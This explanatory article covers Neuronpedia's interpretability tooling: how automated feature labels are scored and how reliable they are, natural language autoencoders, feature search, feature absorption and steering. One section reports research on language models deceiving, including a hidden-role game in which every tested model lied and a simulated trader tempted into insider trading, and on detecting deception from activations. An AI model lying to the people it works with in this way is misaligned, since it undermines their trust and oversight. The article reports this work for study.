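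A label that scores 0.80 would be less reliable in practice, because real text contains far fewer active passages than the test does. The "lens" feature is active on 0.004% of tokens. In 10,000 random texts of 32 tokens each, it would be active on about 13 tokens, and so in at most 13 texts. With the error rates above, the model would find about 9 of these texts and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so roughly 99% of the texts it selected would not activate the feature. Detection scores are therefore useful for comparing labels, but they don't show how often a label would be right on ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues also concluded that the test needs a better way of choosing texts that don't activate the feature.

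To check whether the scores match human judgement, the researchers had people rate how well labels described 81 features in a total of 700 texts. They also estimated what each method would cost with Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model and 100 texts per feature.

| Method | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
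| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |

Writing labels cost much less than scoring them, about $200 for a million features. At those prices, the 50 million labels that Neuronpedia held in March 2025 would cost around $10,000 to write and $294,000 to score by detection.

### How well labels score

OpenAI's original neuron labels scored poorly. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8. Ordinary neurons were also hard to label in more recent tests. In *Sparse Transformer*, the smallest ordinary model scored 0.565 on detection, barely above guessing, while a model built to use few neurons at a time scored 0.866.

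Labels for SAE features score higher than labels for neurons, but their quality varies widely. In a sample that Paulo and colleagues did not select by score, a label about female pronouns and nouns scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another described nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers most nouns, and scored 0.68 and 0.56. The researchers and Neuronpedia jointly released the labels for several Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B SAEs, so some of the group's labels are on the site.

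A stronger labelling model did not help much. Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as those by Llama 3.1 70B, and both were similar to labels by a human. The choice of example texts had a clearer effect. The researchers labelled more than 500 features and tested each label on 100 texts that did not activate the feature and 100 that did, with ten of the activating texts drawn from each tenth of the feature's activation range. Labels based only on the strongest activations were good at excluding texts that did not activate the feature but missed many of the weaker activations, while those based on the whole range covered more but were sometimes too broad to be informative.

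Neuronpedia's own methods show the labelling model text around activation peaks, so their labels probably describe strong activations better than weaker ones. This may not show up in the scores if the test also concentrates on strong activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores on randomly chosen text than on a mixture of random and top examples. The learned features still scored higher than the alternatives, so the problem affected the apparent quality of the labels more than the ranking of the methods.

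All of these scores depend on what a feature responds to, but some features are easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. No simple description fit the texts that activate it, and its detection score was 0.6. They then tried changing features and testing whether the label matched the resulting text. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test on average, so a low score on an ordinary test may just mean that the label describes what activates the feature when it should describe the feature's effects.

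### Whether the same label gets the same score twice

A score is only useful if scoring the same feature again gives about the same result. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing one part of the process at a time and rescoring the same features. They used about 250 features per experiment, from SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

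They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value near 1 means that both good and bad features stay that way. The researchers considered anything below 0.50 poor. Each cell gives the result for Pythia first and Apertus second.

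| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of activating texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

The random draw matters most to someone reading a single score. With simulation or detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Average scores were much steadier. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different collections of text.

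The findings are less bleak for two reasons. First, a feature may score differently on computer code and on Wikipedia because it behaves differently there, although van der Ben and colleagues also saw large changes between two collections of general web text. Second, the intraclass correlation is low whenever features have similar scores, even if each score changes only a little. In either case, it is still hard for a researcher to pick the best-labelled features from a list.

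The results for fuzzing are hard to reconcile with those of Paulo and colleagues, who found that it matched human ratings best. A score with a reliability of about 0.25 should rarely have a correlation above 0.5 (the square root of 0.25) with any other measure, but they reported 0.69. Their version of the test was probably more reliable, perhaps because it used different models or more texts per feature. Detection seems the safer choice until someone repeats both studies with the same set-up.

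### Good scores on untrained models

Even a steady, high score would leave open whether a feature matters to the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on models that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in these versions:

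- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training began
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size
- a model with random weights except in the tables that represent its input and output tokens
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared

Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing. For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. The scores differed more in smaller models, which is consistent with Anthropic's earlier test, which found noticeable differences between trained and untrained one-layer models.

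The control helps explain the result. A random network still turns the same token into a similar vector each time, so an SAE can find a direction for the word "span", and "the word span" is then an accurate label. In the control, a token no longer had a consistent vector, and the scores fell. So the labels for the random models could correctly describe when features were active, but they couldn't describe anything the models had learned, because the models were untrained.

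Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas, while features in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

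The study shows that a high average score cannot prove that SAEs capture something from trained models, but it doesn't show that they capture nothing, and its researchers explicitly reject that reading. For a Neuronpedia user, a well-scored label such as "adjust" in an early layer is less interesting than an equally well-scored label for a pattern that many different words can express.

### Labels for neurons and the community explanations

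Labelling neurons became more important again in November 2026, when Neuronpedia added 8.6 million neurons. Researchers disagree about whether one short label can describe a neuron.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuronScope* that a single label usually can't describe everything a neuron responds to. Their system breaks a broad description into separate conditions, groups similar ones, and writes a label for each group. It then scores each label and revises it several times. In three language models, it found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 concepts per neuron, depending on the model and layer. Revision raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66. Neuronpedia's standard methods have no such revision step.

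Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, was more optimistic in October 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI. With newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. He gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both fox faces and the fronts of cars. He reinterprets it as a detector of pointy objects, which also explains why it responds to cats' faces but not to a snail's shell.

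These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a system that looks for separate conditions might count foxes and cars as two concepts, while Cammarata counts them as one. A broad label is acceptable if it correctly predicts new cases, as "pointy objects" apparently does. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, doubts that such labels can ever guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. The 90% is Cammarata's preliminary estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B.

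The November 2026 release on Neuronpedia also advertised 1.3 million "Community Explanations". Despite the name, it is very unlikely that people wrote them, because there are more than 100 times as many as the 2023 game produced. At one explanation per neuron, they would cover 15% of the new collection.

Neuronpedia's credit system makes the word "community" ambiguous. The site may credit users by name when they add an explanation or vote on one. But on the page for the "lens" feature, a label written by the language model o4-mini also carries a username, with the words "Triggered by", because that user requested it.

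Language models probably wrote most of the 1.3 million explanations, and researchers outside Neuronpedia probably contributed them in bulk. OpenAI's set for GPT-2 XL has 307,200 labels, so a few collections of that size would account for most of the total. Nobody has confirmed this. Until it is clear who wrote the explanations, they should not count as human judgements in any comparison with machine-written labels.

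### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Neuronpedia began hosting a tool called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which can produce labels without example texts by translating an activation vector directly into English. An NLA is similar to an SAE, but it produces a written description instead of a list of active features.

An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the language model under study, as Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe:

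1. The activation verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which an activation vector replaces the vector of one token. It writes a description of what the vector represents.
2. The activation reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. It uses the model's layers up to the one that the activation came from, followed by a learned adjustment.

Both copies first train on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. They then train together. The reconstructor learns to reduce the squared distance between its vector and the original, and the verbalizer receives a higher reward when that distance is smaller. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its earlier style, because the two copies could otherwise develop a code that people can't read.

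For NLAs trained on three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 0.6 to 0.8 of the variation in activations. A value of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of the squared error from always guessing the average activation.

Anthropic trained Neuronpedia's first two NLAs, which explain activations in Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The site's developers then tried giving the verbalizer the vector of a single SAE feature. Lin and Chanin (2026) reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that this sometimes produced reasonable labels that matched the feature's top texts. They listed lower cost and fewer arbitrary choices about prompts and examples as advantages. But they had "no idea why this (sometimes) works" and advised readers to take the results with "a massive block of salt".

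It is surprising that the verbalizer can explain single features at all, because it was trained on complete activations, which combine many features and look quite different from a single feature's direction. Francesco Zaffino, a contributor to the site, later made feature vectors look more like complete activations before passing them to the verbalizer. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports that this tended to make the explanations less dependent on random quirks of the model. Zaffino also labelled one model's features with another model's NLA, after mapping between their activations.

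Neuronpedia also tried using NLAs to score labels from other sources. Its three methods all use cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

| Method | What it compares | Result, according to Lin and Chanin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nla_reconstructor | The vector that the reconstructor produces from the label, and the feature's own vector | Works poorly; almost always a very bad score |
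| nla_verbalizer | The label's text and the verbalizer's text, each turned into a vector that represents its meaning | Works okay |
| nla_verbalizer_last | The same, but with only the last paragraph of the verbalizer's text | Works slightly better |

Lin and Chanin suspect that the first method has a conceptual error, because the reconstructor's vector probably needs some adjustment before the comparison. They call the last method "extremely hacky". It works only because these NLAs tend to write three paragraphs, two about the wider context and one about the token itself. A feature vector doesn't come from any particular text, so any context the verbalizer describes may be made up. That could be why leaving it out helps.

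The two text-based scores measure whether two machine-written descriptions agree. Unlike detection, they don't test whether either description predicts activations, so two descriptions that are wrong in the same way still get a high score.

Lin and Chanin warn that NLAs can confabulate, producing fluent but incorrect explanations. Šekrst and Geld argue that the training itself allows this. The reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the right vector, and a false description can provide it. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "recipe" for activations from contracts and "contract" for activations from recipes. A reconstructor trained alongside it could learn the swap and reproduce every vector correctly. The initial examples and the style penalty make such a simple swap unlikely, but nothing in the later training rewards a description for being true.

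An experiment by a researcher named Chalnev, described in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Descriptions from a similar system picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers applied directly to the activations were better at determining what they contained.

Some NLA descriptions have held up when researchers tested them by changing the model's activations. When Claude was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, an NLA description mentioned an intention to end on "rabbit". Anthropic's researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. The line then ended on "mouse" about half the time. This is better evidence than a good reconstruction because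 it tested a prediction about the model's behaviour.

Researchers have also started to develop tests with known answers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by writers with nine native languages to check whether an NLA can recover each writer's native language from a model's activations. Neuronpedia had asked for reliable tests of this kind in May 2026. No comparable test has yet established how often NLA labels for SAE features are correct.

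## How does a user find a feature among millions?

Users who know a feature's identifier can go straight to its page. For everyone else, Neuronpedia offers two kinds of search. A label search compares the query with feature labels, while a search by inference runs a text through the model and lists the features that activate.

### Searching by meaning

A label search can match texts that have no words in common, so a search for "lying" should find a feature labelled "deception". A language model turns each label and the query into an embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of a text, and the software ranks the labels by how similar their vectors are to the query's. SourcePulse's *neuronpedia by hijohnnylin*, a summary of the site's code, notes that this search needs an OpenAI API key, so OpenAI's models presumably produce the vectors.

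The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ · ‖v‖)

Here q is the query's vector and v is the label's. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the ranking works. Suppose the query "deception" has the vector (3, 4):

| Label | Vector | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| deception and betrayal | (4, 3) | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
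| secrecy in interactions | (0, 5) | 20 / 25 = 0.80 |
| bananas | (4, −3) | 0 / 25 = 0 |

The ranking uses only the labels, so the site doesn't have to run the model. Users can search all labels at once or limit the search to a release, a model or particular SAEs, as the form on Neuronpedia's *Temporal Feature Analysis* page shows. For some releases, such as EleutherAI's *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B*, the site has not enabled search by inference, so a label search is the only option.

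The weakness of searching by label is that the results depend on what the labelling model generated. Feature 9246 in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small has two labels on Neuronpedia. The label from GPT-3.5-Turbo describes phrases about searching or looking for something, while the one from GPT-4o-mini describes the word "search" and its variations. A query about looking for lost keys is much closer to the first label than to the second. With only the second label, the feature might appear far down the list, even if it is active on exactly the right phrases.

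### Searching by inference

Search by inference doesn't need labels. The user enters a text, and the site runs it through the model and the chosen SAEs, then shows which features were active and on which tokens. By default, it ranks features by their highest activation on any token.

The user can also select specific tokens, and the site then ranks features by the sum of their activations on those tokens. In Neuronpedia's example, the user selects the two words of the title in a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*, and the first result is a feature that is active on "Great". This could happen if the feature had activations of 10 on "Great" and 0 on "Expectations", because its sum of 10 would rank above the sum of 9 for a whole-title feature with activations of 4 and 5.

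In April 2025 the site added a version that lists the top features for each token separately. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) demonstrates it with a text about Magna Carta. The site sorts the results by how many tokens activated each feature. The first result was active on 14 tokens and had a label about historical references.

Ranking by the number of tokens favours features that are active on almost everything, so the tool lets users hide features above a chosen activation density. They can also hide the special token that marks the beginning of a text, because its activations can be high enough to obscure the others. A density limit strict enough to remove noise could also remove features for common concepts, such as punctuation. This version of the search covers only one SAE at a time, so a user who does not know which layer to look in has to repeat it.

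### Maps and similar features

Maps help people who want to browse without a specific query. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) maps 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. It uses UMAP, a method designed to keep similar high-dimensional vectors close together when arranging them on a flat surface. Many of the features concern programming. Flattening thousands of dimensions into two distorts some distances, and a language model named the clusters, so both the layout and the labels can mislead.

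A feature page's list of similar features is more precise. It uses the features' directions and no text, so a user who has found one relevant feature can use the list to find others with poor labels. EleutherAI has proposed using such neighbours to test labels, because a precise label should distinguish a feature from those most like it.

### Looking for a deception feature

A safety researcher would naturally search for deception. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features whose labels suggested deception were active when a model lied. They gave models the transcript of a party game in which the model secretly leads one team. The other players ask which side it is on, and an honest answer would probably lose it the game. All 38 models lied at least once.

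They then checked Gemma Scope features on examples of these lies. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the examples. Only feature 5665, whose label is about secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. A label search for "deception" would probably rank the first two features near the top and feature 5665 lower.

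DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and many of their samples were small. They suggest that the labels may be wrong or that deception may be spread over many features. The labels could also be accurate, but for features that respond to the topic of deception rather than to the act of deceiving. A labelling model is given passages from ordinary text, where deception usually appears as a topic. A model that falsely claims to be on the other team is deceiving without mentioning deception. Users should therefore test a candidate feature on actual lies as well as on sentences that contain the word "lie".

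Searching by inference starts from such a lie, but much of what it returns will have nothing to do with lying. For a false claim in a political game, the top features might concern politics, games or the name of the team, along with features that are active on most text. One remedy is to compare two groups of texts and rank each feature by the difference in its average activation:

difference = |average in group 1 − average in group 2|

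DeLeeuw and colleagues did this for a simulated stock trader, using 149 prompts that tempted a Llama model to trade on inside information. They compared cases where it made the trade with cases where it refused. The features that differed most included ones labelled "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns". They took this as a sign that the SAE captures ethical decision-making. A simpler explanation is that text about carrying out a trade contains more quantities and trading code than text about refusing one.

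*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) used a more direct contrast between instructions to answer truthfully and instructions to deceive. For each layer, it picked the two features whose activations differed most. Some were active almost exclusively under one of the two instructions. However, such a feature might respond to the instruction to lie rather than to lying itself, so it would also need to be tested on lies the model wasn't told to tell.

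An SAE's features may also contain information about a concept even when no single feature represents it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained classifiers to detect deception in Gemma 2 27B, using either the model's activations or the SAE features computed from them. On most datasets, the classifiers that used features did about as well as those that used activations, or slightly worse. So an SAE can preserve much of the signal about deception even if a search for "deception" finds nothing useful.

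### One concept, several features

An SAE may split a concept across several features, and a larger SAE often splits it more finely. Researchers call this feature splitting. For instance, a small SAE might have one feature for mathematics, while a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) using the first letters of words, where the correct answer is always known. They used Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. For comparison, they used examples with known answers to train probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept directly from the model's activations.

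In one layer 0 SAE, they found two features for words beginning with L. Feature 7112 was active on words with a lowercase l, and feature 7657 on words with a capital L. To detect such splits, they measured how well a classifier could recognise the letter from one feature, then from two, and so on. Their measure was the F1 score:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the classifier's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. A feature counted as part of a split if adding it raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03.

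Splitting makes search results incomplete, but usually not misleading. Someone who finds the lowercase feature can look for its partner, and Chanin and colleagues point out that two separate features may be more useful than one. Splitting also means that a large SAE contains fewer new concepts than its size suggests. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which only a third of the features in an SAE of twice the size represented new concepts.

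### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a general feature doesn't activate in some cases because a more specific feature also represents the general concept in those cases.

In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short". Feature 1085 was active on "short" and its variants. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the similarity for feature 6510. But its activation on "short" was about five times as strong as feature 6510's activation on other words, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

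Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used this information by asking it for the word's first letter and setting individual features to zero. Removing feature 1085 lowered the model's score for S, relative to other letters, far more than removing any other feature. After they took the S component out of feature 1085's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model had used the first letter of "short", but the SAE had stored it under another feature.

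The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE learns this arrangement. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are two directions of length 1 at right angles, and that the vector for the word "short" is their sum. An SAE could represent the two words below in either of these ways:

| Word | Separate features: S, "short" | With absorption: S, "short" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sun | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| short | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

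With absorption, the "short" feature points halfway between the two original directions. An activation of 1.41 (the square root of 2) along it reproduces the whole vector for "short". Both arrangements reconstruct that word without error, but the activations add up to 2 with separate features and 1.41 with absorption. With α = 0.01, the losses are 0.020 and 0.014, so training favours absorption.

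This happens because the word "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with artificial data built from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in such a case.

Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the main features are completely inactive and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. The method also cannot measure absorption after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already moved information about the letter to a later token.

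The label "starts with S" could mislead a user, because the strongest passages on the page would all support it. A search by inference for "short" would not return feature 6510, so the user might conclude that the model does not represent the word's first letter. Absorption could also explain why the feature for Arabic script missed the prefix "al-" where another feature was active.

### Training the same SAE twice

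Even without absorption, the features in the database depend partly on chance. An SAE starts training with random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their seed.

Features have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to pair them. They ran an algorithm that finds the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

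SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight. This unmatched share fell slowly with more seeds, and the trend suggested that it would not reach zero.

Some of the unmatched features would be useful search results. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its closest partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and that label scored 0.56. A user could find the legal feature only if the researchers had uploaded the SAE that contained it. Shared features had better labels on average, so chance affects obscure features more than clear ones.

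The 30% figure does not apply to all SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap when they trained for longer, used fewer features, or used an L1 sparsity penalty instead of TopK. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty, reported that more than 90% of features were shared. With a threshold of 0.7, two features also count as different when they overlap substantially but divide a concept in slightly different places.

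It therefore makes sense to look in several SAEs, but they are not always independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope began with the same seed. Finding a feature in several neighbouring layers of Gemma Scope is weaker evidence that the feature is stable than the same result from separately seeded SAEs.

### What an empty result means

A search on Neuronpedia covers only the features that particular SAEs found in a model, so an empty result does not prove that the model lacks a concept. The feature may be poorly labeled, or the concept may be split among several narrower features. The feature may also be missing from one SAE but present in another trained with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose therefore describe an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

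When a search finds no feature for a concept, a researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier, on examples with known answers. In the first-letter experiments, probes did better than the best single feature in every SAE. If a probe works where no feature does, the activations contain the information, but an experiment like the one on "short" is still needed to show that the model uses it. If the probe fails, the model may still store the information in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to detect.

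### Matryoshka SAEs

Absorption results from the way researchers train SAEs, so a different training method might prevent it. Bussmann and colleagues developed a method for training Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE contains several smaller SAEs, each made up of the first features of the whole. Their version for Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 features, and the smaller SAEs used the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720.

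Each group has to reconstruct the activation without help from later features. Leaving out a small extra term, the loss is the sum of all the reconstruction errors:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x is the activation vector and x̂ₘ is its reconstruction from the first m features. The number of active features is limited separately.

In the earlier example, suppose that "starts with S" belongs to the first group and "short" only to the full SAE. If the S feature is inactive on "short", the first group reconstructs nothing and has an error of 2. If it is active, the error falls to 1, because only the "short" direction is missing. The full SAE has no error in either case. Absorption would now add 1 to the reconstruction error and reduce the sparsity penalties by less than 0.02, even if each group had its own penalty, so the S feature stays active.

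Bussmann and colleagues compared their design with BatchTopK, an otherwise similar SAE that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens. These results are for SAEs with an average of 40 active features per token:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

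The absorption rate is the share of words that a probe classifies correctly but whose first letter has been absorbed into another feature. The improvement is large for a small loss in reconstruction, although training took about 50% longer. Matryoshka features also isolated concepts better, so removing one concept affected others less. Their labels scored about as well as those for BatchTopK features, which suggests that label scores reveal little about absorption.

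Chanin has since trained Matryoshka SAEs that Neuronpedia hosts. Lin reports an absorption score of 0.05 for the one at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which matches the original result. He also searched this SAE for a feature that is active on words starting with z. He entered several such words in the token search and raised the density limit, because a general feature should be active more often than one for "zebra". He then tested the most promising feature on 427 words from an English Scrabble list, and it was active on all of them.

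Lin cautioned that this did not mean absorption was solved. His test also measured only recall, so a feature active on every English word would have passed. The label "starts with z" still needs a second test on words that begin with other letters.

The features of Matryoshka SAEs still depend on the seed. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested design keeps early features general but does not guarantee that the same ones will appear in each training run. Paulo and Belrose mention that researchers have addressed the problem more directly by training two TopK SAEs with different seeds and pushing their features to agree. This improved the SAEs, but features that two SAEs are trained to share are weaker evidence about the model than features they learn independently.

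## What does steering a model on the site show?

A feature's page records when the feature is active, and steering can reveal how the feature affects the model's output. Neuronpedia's steering tool adds the feature's direction to the model's activations while the model writes, and shows the result next to an unsteered reply to the same message. Neuronpedia's *Steering* page compares steering to Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic steered its model Claude towards the topic of the Golden Gate Bridge.

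### Adding a direction

By default, the tool changes each activation vector h at the feature's layer like this:

h′ = h + s · d

Here d is the feature's decoder direction and s is the strength, which the user sets with a slider. A positive strength adds the feature and a negative one subtracts it. The remaining layers then run as usual on h′.

In a small example, h = (3, −1), d = (0.6, 0.8), and no layers follow. The two candidate tokens are " the", with the vector (1, −0.5), and " bridge", with the vector (0.5, 1). Each token's logit is the dot product of its vector with h′.

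| Strength | h′ | Logit of " the" | Logit of " bridge" | Probability of " bridge" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | (1.8, −2.6) | 3.1 | −1.7 | 0.8% |
| 0 | (3, −1) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 2 | (4.2, 0.6) | 3.9 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 10 | (9, 7) | 5.5 | 11.5 | 99.8% |

The output also depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks from these probabilities. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token, so a strength of 2 would not change the output, even though it makes " bridge" almost five times as likely. The output would change only above a strength of about 3.3. At temperature 1, a strength of 2 would produce " bridge" about one time in four.

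Above temperature 0, two replies can differ by chance alone. The tool lets users fix the seed, a number that determines the random choices, so that they can get the same pair of replies again. That pair may not be typical, because if steering changes one early token, the rest of the reply can change greatly. Users should therefore try several seeds before drawing a conclusion.

Users can combine several features, steer from an attribution graph, or upload their own vector, such as a probe's direction. They can also share a chat as a link. Programs can send up to 240 steering requests an hour through the API, according to Neuronpedia.

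The tool offers two other methods. One, orthogonal decomposition, splits h into the part along d and the rest, then multiplies only the part along d by the strength. In the example, the part along d is (0.6, 0.8) and the rest is (2.4, −1.8). A strength of 0 removes the part along d and leaves only the rest. Under the default method, a strength of 0 changes nothing. The other method, the projection cap, comes from the Assistant Axis research described below.

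### Why too much strength breaks the text

At a strength of 10, the added vector in the example is about three times as long as h. The model's information about the prompt is in h, while the added vector is the same at every position. If s is large enough, the same few tokens become the most likely whatever the text so far. In the example, the model would probably repeat " bridge".

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give an example of how the effect of steering depends on its strength. They steered a Gemma 2 model with feature 8827 in layer 22, a feature whose top output tokens are all forms of "hair", and asked the model to continue the words "She saw". At a low strength, the continuation was about a woman in black clothes, with no sign of the feature. At a well-chosen strength, it described a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a high strength, the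 model only repeated "hair".

The tool's presence penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared, could hide this symptom without making the steering any gentler.

No single strength suits every feature. One of Neuronpedia's code examples uses a strength of 38.5 with a multiplier of 4, for a total of 154. Another gives a custom vector for dinosaurs a default strength of 44. Users have to raise the strength until the topic appears and stop before the text becomes incoherent.

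### What a changed reply is evidence for

Steering shows whether adding a feature's direction at a given strength reliably changes the model's output. This is better evidence of the direction's effect than the list of output tokens on the feature's page, because steering runs the model's later layers, which the list ignores.

Steering shows how a feature affects the model's output, but not whether its label correctly describes what activates it. Arad and colleagues describe a feature in layer 8 that is strongly active on the word "primary". Steering hard with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". For feature 6820 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the top output token is "contact", but the steered text was full of "lenses". Somebody who judged these features only by their steered text might label them "school" and "lenses" and be wrong about what activates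 them. A feature that fails to steer may also still have an accurate label for the texts that activate it.

Steering also doesn't show that the model uses the feature this way when nobody intervenes. It adds the feature's direction where the feature was inactive, often at strengths the feature never reaches on ordinary text. To study normal use, a researcher has to remove the feature where it is naturally active and see what changes, as in the first-letter experiment on the word "short".

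A negative strength is only a rough substitute for this. Suppose a feature's activation is 3 on one token and 0 on all the others. A strength of −3 cancels the activation on that token but lowers the activation on every other token to −3, a value that an SAE feature never takes by itself.

### AxBench

Individual examples can't show how well steering works in general. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering on a large scale in *AxBench*, using the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma 2 9B (layers 20 and 31). For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features. They also used each feature's maximum activation from Neuronpedia to scale the steering strength.

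For every concept, the model answered 10 ordinary instructions at 14 different strengths. Half of the instructions served to choose the best strength and the other half to score it. A language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contained the concept (c), whether it followed the instruction (i), and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

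A zero on any question makes the whole score zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a later paper that uses the same scoring, gives examples. Steered with a feature for alcohol, the model translated "good evening" into French correctly and then added a warning about drinking. The reply scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. Steered with a feature for China, the model answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That reply scored 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so 0 overall.

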